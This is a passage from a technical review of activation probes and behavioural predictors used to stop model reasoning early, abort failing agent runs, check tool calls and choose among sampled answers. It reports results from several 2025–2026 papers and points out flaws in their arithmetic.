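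Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) later built *LYNX*, which stops the model while it is running. It checks its probe only when the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To label the training data, they cut the chain of reasoning at each of these words, made the model answer at once and recorded whether the answer was right. On a simple word problem, the probe put the chance of a right answer at 84% at the first such word and nearly 100% at the second, so the system stopped after 258 tokens instead of 1,105. They trained the probe on mathematics problems and used it with the same thresholds on every test. The table shows the results for QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the share of tokens saved in brackets.

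| Test set | No early exit | 95% confidence setting | 80% confidence setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.2% | 93.7% (26%) | 90.4% (45%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8% (22%) | 87.0% (36%) |
| AMC 2023 (40 competition problems) | 90.0% | 82.5% (26%) | 77.5% (41%) |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 70.0% | 63.3% (19%) | 50.0% (33%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9% (25%) | 84.9% (46%) |

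The losses are largest on the two competition sets, although the drop on AIME at the 95% setting is only two problems. But a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved on MATH-500 from 68.0% to 76.2%. The paper's abstract reports this as a 12-point gain, but it is 8.2 points, or 12% in relative terms. One likely reason for the gain is the limit of 13,000 tokens on each chain. Stopping early lets the model answer some problems on which it would otherwise have run out of tokens.

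Akgül and colleagues set their thresholds by conformal prediction and claim that the chosen confidence level limits the share of exits that are wrong, but the standard guarantee does not cover that share. The system also checks at every "wait" and stops the first time the check passes, which gives it repeated chances to stop too soon. The exit rule printed in the paper becomes looser as the confidence setting rises, but in the results exits become stricter. The worked example uses a different rule that fits the results, under which the system exits only when "safe to exit" is the only label in the list of possible labels.

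The approach also works on much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, to multiple-choice questions. Linear probes on single tokens performed close to chance, so they used probes that learn which tokens in the chain to weight most. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stopping once the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The abstract gives different savings, of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

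The MMLU savings are larger because many of its questions need only recall, and the probe could often predict the answer near the start of the chain. But a confident prediction can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that follows the rules of Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. Stopping at 80% confidence would have returned the wrong answer.

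Stopping rules that don't read activations have the same risk. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for a trial answer at every step on five benchmarks. When a rule stopped at the first trial answer with an output confidence above 0.95, the answer was wrong 44% of the time. When another rule stopped after three identical trial answers in a row, the answer was wrong 64% of the time. The models would have got some of these problems wrong even without stopping early.

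Learned exit rules can also stop later than necessary. *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports the best balance of accuracy and savings when the test problems resemble the training data. On GPQA, when the answer appeared early in the chain, its detector typically stopped well after that point.

Stopping a model's reasoning only once its confidence is high saves the least computation when the model is failing. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that reasoning chains leading to right answers soon settle at a high confidence, while those leading to wrong answers run longer and their confidence keeps fluctuating. Cutting the wrong chains short requires a rule that stops reasoning when it is likely to fail, which matters most for agents that work over many rounds.

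## Aborting the runs of language agents

A language agent works in rounds. In each, the model writes an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result. A run can last two rounds or a hundred, and its outcome often stays unknown until the end. For example, a coding agent finishes its patch before any test shows whether the patch works. Wang, Lyu and colleagues note in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) that failed runs also tend to be longer than successful ones. Because the model processes a growing history in every round, the last rounds of a failing run usually take the most computation, and aborting early avoids them.

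When a run is checked in every round, each check is another chance to abort a run that would have succeeded. Suppose two checks each let 98% of good runs through. If both stop the same runs, 98% of good runs finish, but if they stop different ones, only 96% do. With six such checks, the share could fall to 88%. Success recall, the share of good runs that the abort rule lets finish, therefore depends on how much the checks' mistakes overlap as well as on their separate pass rates.

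Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, worked out when aborting lowers the cost of each success:

cost per success with aborts / cost per success without = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Aborting pays when g > m + r, where g is the share of the running cost that aborts save, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r is the share of good runs lost. A rule that loses 10% of good runs must therefore save more than 10% of the running cost. A linear probe keeps m close to zero, but a large model that judges the run may not. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged 425 coding runs by the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the checks cost $33.20 and the runs cost $28.44. The formula includes only running costs, so it understates the harm of a false abort whenever a success is worth more than the cost of its tokens.

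### A probe for each round

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, designed an abort rule that aims at a chosen success recall for the whole run. It places a gate at each of the first six rounds, and a run continues only if it passes every gate it reaches. They build this cascade as follows:

1. For each of the six rounds, they train a logistic probe on the activation of the last token of the agent's action, at one fixed layer. The probe learns from runs still going at that round and predicts whether the run will eventually fail.
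2. They give each gate a recall budget, the share of good runs it must let through, and use a set of calibration runs to turn the budget into a threshold.
3. They try six budgets per gate, from 85% to 100%, where 100% switches the gate off. That makes 6^6, or 46,656, combinations, and they simulate each one on a separate set of validation runs.
4. They discard every combination whose success recall on the validation runs is less than two percentage points above the target. Of the rest, they use the one that saves the most tokens. If none is left, the system aborts nothing.
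5. If they need a formal guarantee, they freeze the cascade and test it on fresh runs.

The threshold in step 2 has to allow for chance in the calibration sample. If a gate passes 109 of 114 good calibration runs, its observed pass rate is 95.6%, but its true rate could be well below 95%. Ruan and colleagues therefore use the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. When k of n good runs pass, the bound is the true pass rate at which k or more would pass only 5% of the time. They choose the lowest threshold whose bound meets the budget. With 114 good runs and a budget of 95%, the gate may stop at most one of them, because stopping two would put the bound below 95%.

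Conformal thresholds, which the previous section described for single answers, are less strict because their guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples. In a test with one gate and a target of letting through 95% of good runs, they saved more tokens than the Clopper-Pearson gates but let through only 93.3% for one model and 94.0% for another. The Clopper-Pearson gates let through 96.6% to 97.7%.

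### The data a guarantee requires

The two-point margin in step 4 guards against luck but guarantees nothing, because the search picks the best of thousands of combinations on the same validation runs. A guarantee requires runs that played no part in the search. Suppose the frozen cascade has a true success recall of p, and n fresh runs succeed when nothing stops them. If the runs are independent, the chance that the cascade lets all n finish is p^n. The lower bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

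p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successes, the bound is 97.4%. No cascade can be certified at a higher level from that sample, even one that never aborts a run. If the cascade makes no false aborts in the test, certifying it at 98% requires 149 successes, and certifying it at 99% requires 299. A single false abort raises the requirement for 98% to 236. Certification takes many runs when the agent is weak, since an agent that succeeds in 22% of its runs needs about 1,350 runs to produce 299 successes.

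The binomial calculation also treats the runs as independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. One environment in the experiments has 100 tasks with eight runs each, and a fifth of the tasks go to calibration, so the good runs that set the thresholds come from at most 20 tasks. If the probe's scores are wrong on one task, it may stop several good runs of that task. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the bound implies, and a strict certificate would need fresh tasks as well as fresh runs.

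### Savings in two environments

Ruan and colleagues tested the cascade in TextCraft, a text game in which the agent follows multi-step recipes to make an item, and WebShop, a simulated shop in which it finds and buys a product that fits a request. They used three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded 800 runs in each environment, with eight runs on each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four on each of 200 tasks in WebShop. They repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the tasks. The table shows the average share of generated tokens saved. The single gate is the best rule that checks the run in only one round.

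| Environment and model | Single gate, 90% recall | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

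At 90% recall, the cascade saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much as the single gate. It reduced the tokens used per success by 16% to 56%, calculated with the formula above and ignoring the overhead of monitoring.

The cascade's advantage over a single gate was largest in WebShop, where two of the models became predictable only after the first round or two. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 in round 1 to 0.90 in round 3. Ruan and colleagues explain the gap this way: a single gate must commit to one round, while a cascade can act in any round where the signal is good. But a single gate in round 3 would have had an AUROC of 0.90, so the single gate's saving of 8.3% is surprisingly low.

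Average recall stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target throughout, but individual splits sometimes missed it. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, one to four of the 20 splits fell short, depending on the target. Without the two-point margin, up to twelve fell short.

To test whether the system needs activations, the researchers replaced the probe with a logistic model that used only the agent's visible behaviour and output confidence. Its inputs were the average log-probability of the tokens in each action, the amount of text so far and the number of earlier error messages. At 95% recall, this model saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, where the probe saved 41.6%, and 24.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, where the probe saved 42.2%. The behavioural signal was close to useless in round 1 and became informative only around rounds 3 and 4, when more than a third of the runs had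 already finished. Adding the behavioural measures to the activations brought no further gain, although the savings in the table come from this combined version.

The behavioural model was deliberately simple, and better ones exist. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) used decision trees on the ten least likely tokens of each step, the length of each step and the overlap between neighbouring steps. For a 30-billion-parameter agent small enough to run on a laptop, this cut the energy wasted on failed runs by 15% to 20% and lost fewer than 5% of the successful runs. The tasks were web research and coding, so the result does not show how the method would compare with a probe in TextCraft or WebShop.

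Ruan and colleagues also tested their method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with 477 runs per model. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in about half of its runs, and at a recall target of 95% the cascade saved 10.7% of tokens, while the single gate saved 3.3%. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 22%, which left too few successful runs to justify strict thresholds, and the cascade saved only 2% to 4%. They present this as evidence that the method fails safely. That holds for the smaller model, but for Qwen-2.5-7B average recall fell slightly below all four targets, for example 94.3% instead of 95%.

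The researchers calculated all of these savings from recorded runs. They fed each finished run back through the model to recover the activations, then worked out where the cascade would have stopped it. They did not operate the cascade live or measure time or money. They note that vLLM, a common program for serving models, can extract activations during generation, but its documented method writes them to shared storage and requires operators to turn off a feature that speeds up the processing of long prompts. They also did not test whether using the saved tokens for further attempts would produce more successes.

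Building the cascade also uses tokens, because it must be trained on complete runs. If 800 training runs use as many tokens as 800 ordinary ones, a system that saves 60.2% of tokens must monitor about 1,330 runs to save that many tokens, and one that saves 24.7% must monitor about 3,240.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar tasks

Each cascade was tested on new tasks from the same environment as its calibration runs. Liang and colleagues show that a threshold can fail badly when the tasks change. Their monitors are small language models that read the text of the agent's last three actions and results at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and estimate the chance of failure. The researchers set the threshold to abort at most 5% of the good runs in a calibration set. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, the threshold aborted 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's good runs. On SWE-bench Pro, where runs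 cost more, the same threshold aborted 27.8% of the good runs.

The monitor ranked runs about equally well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.62 on Verified and 0.61 on Pro among runs that had cost a similar amount so far. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs may partly explain the increase in false aborts, since each check is another chance of one. The median good run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, which means four checks instead of three. One extra check is unlikely to explain most of the increase, so the scores of good runs probably also shifted upwards.

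The cost per success on Pro still fell by 24%, because the aborted runs were expensive. A user who looked only at that figure would approve a rule that loses more than a quarter of the successes.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

An abort rule can reach 90% success recall by using only the difficulty of the task, with no information about how the run is going. If an agent's tasks split like the questions in the earlier example, with 90% success on the easy half and 10% on the hard half, a rule that aborts every run on a hard task keeps 45 of every 50 successes. It also saves nearly half of the tokens if all runs are equally long. However, its recall on the hard tasks is zero, and retrying them doesn't help because the rule aborts the new runs too.

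*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much failure predictors depend on task difficulty, using collections in which the same agent attempted each task several times. It reports both the usual AUROC, which pools all runs, and a within-task AUROC, which compares failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model. In the main collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled figure compare different tasks or models, so almost nothing about the within-task figure can be inferred from it. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5.

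They then tested activations from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each of which had attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. Linear probes read the last token after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, at four different layers. The within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, where guessing would score 0.5. The Laguna sample was large enough to rule out values of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal. The Laguna results also showed that pooled AUROC can be misleading. A baseline that used only three measures of how long the run had lasted had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, yet it was no better than guessing within a task.

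This does not prove that the cascade's probes detect only difficulty, because the cascade's agents were much smaller and did different work. Failures seem easier to detect in smaller or weaker agents. Among 17 models in another of the collections, a predictor based on behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. In coding runs by older Llama models, the signal also grew as the runs progressed, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

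The cascade results could also reflect task difficulty. Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of each split, which prevents a probe from memorising tasks but not from recognising hard ones. They had four or eight runs of every task, enough to compare runs within a task, but they report only AUROCs pooled across tasks. Their token savings hold either way, but it remains uncertain whether a task is worth retrying after an abort.

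Knowing which tasks are hard still helps in deciding how to allocate tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this by drawing from recorded runs until a fixed token budget ran out. With two million tokens, taking tasks in turn solved 53 for the Qwen agent, while choosing the task with the highest estimated chance of success per token solved 162. The second method used information that a new system would lack, namely each task's average token use and the other model's success rates on the same tasks.

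On Laguna's runs they also tested aborting, with a predictor that uses the agent's behaviour after five turns instead of its activations. Aborting alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn. Adding the predictor to the allocation rule did not help. They estimate that a predictor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to start helping with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. The early predictors they tested mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

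### Retrying an aborted run

A retry is likely to succeed if the alarm detected an unlucky run on a task that the agent usually solves. If it detected a hard task, the retry will probably fail too, and the tokens are better used on another task.

Wang and colleagues tested retries on SWE-bench Verified. Their monitor, a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps, so it needs no access to the agent's activations. Without intervention, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the test tasks. They allowed the monitor to abort about 25% of the good runs and restarted every aborted task from the beginning. The success rate rose only to 66.8%, and the agent used 18% more tokens.

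So little changed because the fresh attempts gained about as many successes as they lost. At the reported rates, the monitor aborted 388 of every 1,000 runs, of which 228 would have failed and 160 would have succeeded. The fresh attempts succeeded on about 46 of the 228 but failed on about 44 of the 160.

Retries worked better when the new attempt could use the old one's code. The agent restarted without the earlier conversation, but it could inspect, apply or discard a patch containing the aborted run's edits. It then solved about 66 of the tasks that would have failed and lost only about 14 that would have succeeded. The success rate rose by 5.2 points to 71.8%, a gain of about 26 runs in a test of 100 tasks with five runs each. This used 44% more tokens than running each task once.

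A fresh attempt may also repeat the same mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), Gumaan studied this with single tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate a program such as a calendar. When a call fails, most systems add the call and its error message to the history and let the model continue. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and found that this raised the failed call's average probability among four candidate calls from 0.06 to 0.54.

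The models were mostly copying the failed call from the history. To test whether they had instead misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had received the call. The models were still almost as likely to repeat the failed call, and its presence in the history accounted for 83% of the total effect. A more detailed error message made no measurable difference.

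Gumaan ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Deleting the failed call made repetition worse.

| What the system does after a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Adds an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Deletes the call and the error message | 80% | 33% |
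| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |

Deletion restores the exact context that produced the failed call, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same call again. Blocking the call stopped most of the repetition but did not help the model find the right call. The instruction had no clear effect on repetition, but the model solved more tasks with it, for reasons the experiment does not identify. The experiment used one small model and 24 tasks, so the differences in success are uncertain, but the jump from 31% to 80% is well outside the margin of error.

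The same problem can affect a whole run. If an agent uses greedy decoding and its environment always responds in the same way, restarting from the original prompt reproduces the aborted run, and the probe aborts it again in the same round. Either random sampling or passing on something from the failed attempt, such as the patch in Wang and colleagues' experiment, breaks this cycle.

### Checking single tool calls

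A probe can also check a single tool call before the system runs it. This is especially useful for irreversible actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon (2026) trained a small network to detect wrong tool calls from the model's last-layer activations. The activations come from the start of the function name, the arguments (averaged) and the closing bracket. If the network's score is too high, the system could block the call, ask the user or prompt the model again. The paper reports how well the network detects wrong calls but not what happens after any of these actions.

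On 2,411 calls per model, from domains such as personal finance and health calculations, the probe's accuracy was 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 74% for Qwen-7B and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. A slower method, which asks the model three times and compares the calls, reached 94% to 95%. For Qwen-7B, that method was 94% accurate with almost no false alarms, although it missed 55% of the wrong calls, which implies that only about 11% of the calls were wrong. If both methods were tested on the same calls, approving every call would have been about 89% accurate, compared with 74% for the probe.

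Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, went further and tested an intervention. They first observed that when they asked a model for a tool call ten times without showing it a list of tools, it tended to invent the same tool name repeatedly. This habit causes errors when the real list offers an equivalent tool under another name. Replacing the correct tool with such an equivalent raised the share of wrong tool choices from 22.7% to 50.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.4% to 47.5% for Qwen-3.5-9B.

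Five existing methods that retrain or steer the model to call tools correctly reduced errors with the original tools, but increased them by 2 to 8.5 percentage points when the tools were renamed. None beat the unmodified model on average across six versions of the tool list. Qi and colleagues call this hallucination escape, because the errors move to other versions of the list instead of disappearing.

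They trained logistic probes at every layer on the activation of the last token before the model writes its call. The label was whether the tool list conflicts with the model's habit, not whether the call is wrong. At the best layer, the probes detected conflicts over the choice of tool with about 86% accuracy and conflicts over argument names with 77% to 79%. Among inputs with a conflict, the probe's score also predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for the choice of tool and about 0.75 for argument names. For Llama, the error rate was 20% in the lowest-scoring fifth of these inputs and 81% in the highest-scoring fifth.

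Their intervention, EscapeGuard, acts only when the probe's conflict probability P exceeds 0.6. It then raises the model's attention scores, which control how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, for the names and descriptions of the listed tools:

bonus = 1.8 · (P − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)

At P = 0.8, for example, the bonus is 0.9, which multiplies the weight of those tokens relative to the rest of the prompt by e^0.9, or about 2.5. Once the model has chosen a tool, a second probe controls the same adjustment for the description of that tool's arguments.

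With renamed tools, wrong choices fell from 50.4% to 8.6% for Llama and from 47.5% to 7.1% for Qwen. Across all six versions of the list, the average error rate fell from 41.4% to 17.2% for Llama and from 38.7% to 15.6% for Qwen. The method added 4% to 6% to the running time.

EscapeGuard uses the probe only to decide when to intervene and how strongly. The correction itself comes from the tool list, which already contains the right name, and not from moving activations against an error direction. The method therefore did little where the list lacked the answer. Errors in argument values, such as a wrong date, fell by less than one percentage point on average. The method also helped less when the list included tools with similar names but different functions, and Llama's error rate then fell only from 38.0% to 24.3%. Qi and colleagues have not yet measured hallucination escape over many rounds,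 so it is unknown how many more runs would succeed with these corrections.

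## Resampling and choosing among candidates

Declining a flagged answer leaves the user without one, so a system may instead use the probe to look for a better answer. It can draw a new answer, choose among several, go back to the step where the probe flagged an error, or prompt the model to check its work. All of these take extra computation. A system without a probe could use the same computation for a majority vote, drawing several answers and returning the most common one. Reading activations is therefore worthwhile only if it produces more accurate answers than a majority vote that uses equal computation. It should also be more accurate than choosing a candidate at random, which on average is as accurate as drawing a single answer.

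### Redrawing until the probe accepts

Rejection works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, sampling its tokens at random.
2. The probe scores the answer.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the system returns the answer.
4. Otherwise the system discards it and goes back to step 1. After a set number of attempts it gives up and declines, or returns the attempt with the lowest error score.

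In the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 are right, and the probe accepts 48 of those and 8 of the wrong ones. If every attempt at every question independently has a 60% chance of being right, the same proportions hold in every round. Redrawing until the probe accepts then reaches 48/56, or 85.7%, the same accuracy as declining, but it answers every question. It takes an average of 1/0.56, or about 1.8, attempts per question. Voting needs many more attempts to reach the same accuracy here. If all wrong attempts at a question give the same wrong answer, a vote among three is right 65% of the time, and even a vote among 27 falls just short of 85.7%.

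Now suppose the model always answers 60 of the questions right and the other 40 wrong, while the flags still vary from one attempt to the next. The probe eventually accepts an answer to every question, so accuracy stays at 60%. Right answers take an average of 1.25 attempts and wrong ones take 5, for an overall average of 2.75. Redrawing is worse than declining in this case because the 32 wrong answers that the probe flagged at first eventually reach the user.

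Most sets of questions lie between these extremes. The earlier model, for example, is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% on the other half. With the same probe, redrawing raises accuracy to 97% on the easy half and 31% on the hard half, or 64% overall, with an average of 2.6 attempts per question. A vote among three attempts leaves overall accuracy at 50%, because accuracy falls as much on the hard half as it rises on the easy half. But a probe that detects only difficulty would keep redrawing answers to the hard questions without improving accuracy.

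In a student project report from a Stanford course, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested resampling on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the puzzle solved 54.9% of 406 new problems on the first attempt. Resampling until the probe's estimated chance of a correct answer reached 95%, with a limit of 16 attempts, raised this to 67.5%. Always drawing 16 answers and keeping the best-scoring one gave 67.0%. Stopping at the 95% threshold took 6.3 attempts on average, about 60% fewer.

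An average of 6.3 attempts per problem is high for a model that is right more than half the time. The average would be about that high if a third of the problems used all 16 attempts and the rest passed after one or two, so many problems probably resemble the always-wrong questions in the example. The report gives no result for a plain majority vote, so the probe's own contribution is unclear. Simple arithmetic can check a Countdown answer exactly, so a real system would not need a probe for this task.

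### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N sampling always generates N answers and returns the one with the lowest error score, so its accuracy depends on how well the probe ranks answers to the same question. The probe in the example scores a wrong answer higher than a right one 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Real probes often do worse, and Yuan and colleagues' probe chose answers about as well as random selection.

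Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a network of about 2 million parameters specifically for this ranking. It reads the last-layer activation at the end of each reasoning step and gives the whole answer a score s, which is higher for answers more likely to be right. Training compares each right answer i with each wrong answer j to the same problem:

loss = average of log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The loss falls only when the network scores right answers above wrong answers to the same problem, so recognising hard problems does not lower it. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, training with this loss and choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers gave 85.9% accuracy, compared with 83.9% when the network learned to label each answer separately.

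Even with this training, the ranking was weak. Across four Qwen3 models, the AUROC within a problem was 0.64 to 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.54 to 0.60 on MATH-500. The gains over simple scores, such as the answer's length or its total log-probability, were also small. Over 16 combinations of model and test set, Li and Zhu's network led by 0.6 points on average and 2.4 at most. The comparison favours the simple scores, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each combination after seeing the results. They did not compare the network with a majority vote.

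Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 added at most 1.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500, although the candidates often included a right answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, at least one of the eight candidates was right for 87.1% of the problems, but the network chose a right one for only 56.8%. The network ranked candidates better when the model reasoned at length before answering and the network read only the activations after that reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC among candidates for the same problem then reached 0.88.

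*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) tests a verifier called LiLaVe against a majority vote. LiLaVe uses decision trees to estimate how likely an answer is to be right from the activations of each of its last 16 tokens at five layers, then averages the 80 estimates. For Llama-3.1-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.93 on five sets of maths problems, compared with 0.63 to 0.81 for output confidence.

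Piotrowski and colleagues drew up to 16 answers per question on four problem sets. Best-of-N, which picks the answer with the highest LiLaVe score, could compete with a plain majority vote when there were few candidates but fell behind when there were more. They suggest that each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong answer to happen to score well, an early sign of over-optimisation. A weighted vote, in which each answer counts in proportion to its LiLaVe score, did best on all four sets. A wrong answer can win this vote only if it recurs or few other answers score well. The weighted vote's lead over the plain vote was clearest on MATH. On two sets of school maths problems, the lead was slight and shrank as the number of candidates grew.

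LiLaVe itself takes little compute. It trains in 15 minutes on an ordinary processor from about 5,000 answers per problem set. It scored 1,319 answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a verifier built from an 8-billion-parameter language model took nearly 20 minutes on a GPU. But the 3.4 seconds do not include extracting the activations, which can slow generation considerably, and the model still has to write all the candidates. Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that, with the time to write the candidates included, LiLaVe at best halves the total time compared with a verifier as large as the model.

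Writing candidates takes most of the compute, so they also used the score to decide when to vote. The model writes one answer, and the system draws more and takes a plain vote only if that answer scores too low. On both question sets for which they show results, this beat voting on every question when the budget was small. Some of the gain may come from how the first answer was written rather than from the probe. The model always chose the most likely token for that answer, which usually gives better single answers than the random sampling used for the votes.

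### When a score improves on a vote

Once the candidates exist, a weighted vote takes almost no more compute than a plain one, so the fairest comparison applies both to the same candidates. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with 64 reasoning chains per problem. Its probe, a two-layer network, scores the activation at the end of each step, and a chain's score is the average over its steps. The paper also tests a vote weighted by scores from a separate 7-billion-parameter verifier of the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The column for one chain also gives the average accuracy of choosing at random among the 64. The paper does not report this figure separately for HMMT-25, a set of problems from a maths competition for school students.

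| Model and test set | One chain | Plain vote | Vote weighted by 7B verifier | Vote weighted by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME-25 | 81.3 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT-25 | – | 65.0 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 65.8 | 68.1 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME-25 | 77.5 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, HMMT-25 | – | 70.0 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
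| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 62.3 | 67.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 |

The probe improved on the plain vote in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 6.7 points. Where both figures exist, most of the improvement over a single chain came from voting, not from the probe. The largest gains were on HMMT-25, and the probe had trained on earlier years of the same competition. HMMT-25 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.7 points means two more problems solved.

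Liang, Huang and colleagues also used the scores to make voting faster. Dozens of long chains can fill a GPU's memory, and some then have to wait for others to finish. Their system drops the lowest-scoring unfinished chain whenever the memory is full. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on two years of HMMT problems, this reduced the time per problem from 2,467 to 637 seconds, and accuracy rose from 65.9% to 67.1%. Dropping chains at random would also free memory, so the time saved is weak evidence that the probe is useful. A comparison with DeepConf, which drops chains with low output confidence, is a better test. DeepConf was less accurate in 13 of 15 comparisons, but it also used fewer tokens in 13 of them.

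Choosing a single candidate can beat a majority vote if the scores are good enough. *TrajSelector* (2025) reports a gain of 4.61 points over a majority vote among 32 candidates. However, its scorer, which takes activations as input, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, much larger than a probe.

A vote fails when most candidates are wrong in the same way, so this is where a score can help most. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates these cases, though its verifier is a language model rather than a probe. On GSM8K questions where most candidates were right, the vote picked a right answer 99.7% of the time, the verifier 92.7% and a random choice 84.8%. Over all the GSM8K questions in the comparison, the verifier was slightly ahead, at 76.5% against 75.4%, so it must have done better than the vote on questions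 where right answers were in the minority. On Countdown, the vote was wrong 24.7% of the time and the verifier 3.1%.

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines scoring with voting. The method repeatedly resamples the candidates at random, records the highest-scoring answer in each sample, and returns the answer that wins most often. A wrong candidate with an unusually high score is missing from some samples, so it does not win automatically. With text-reading reward models as scorers, the method beat ordinary best-of-N in 25 of 30 experiments.

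### Branching at the flagged step

Redrawing a whole answer also discards the steps that were right. Branching keeps them:

1. The model writes its solution step by step, and the probe checks each step.
2. If the score passes the threshold, the system draws K versions of the step from the same preceding text.
3. The system keeps the version with the lowest error score, and the model continues from there.

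A system can also branch at every step, without waiting for the probe to flag an error. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) keeps five partial solutions, draws five continuations of each, and keeps the best five of the resulting 25. Its probe has fewer than 10 million parameters. On Qwen3-8B's reasoning, it detected wrong steps almost as well as the best 7-billion-parameter verifier in maths, and better in planning and general knowledge. But writing 25 versions of every step takes about as much compute as writing 25 full solutions, so the method has to be more accurate than a majority vote among 25 full solutions to be worth using.

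Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compared branching with two other responses to an alarm. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four linked steps, on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. In the corrupted versions, they replaced the model's answer to one step with a wrong value and carried that value through any later steps they had written in advance. They planted five types of error: a result too large by one, a wrong operation, a wrong unit, a value ten times too large, and a percentage taken from the wrong base. The corrupted versions and the 500 clean ones made 1,400 solutions in total.

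A linear probe detected the planted errors with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all five models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and above 0.91 on types of error absent from its training. The best measure of output confidence reached only 0.57 to 0.69. Goel and colleagues then tested, on corrupted solutions only, whether the probe could predict which planted errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. Its AUROC was 0.47 to 0.53, about the same as guessing.

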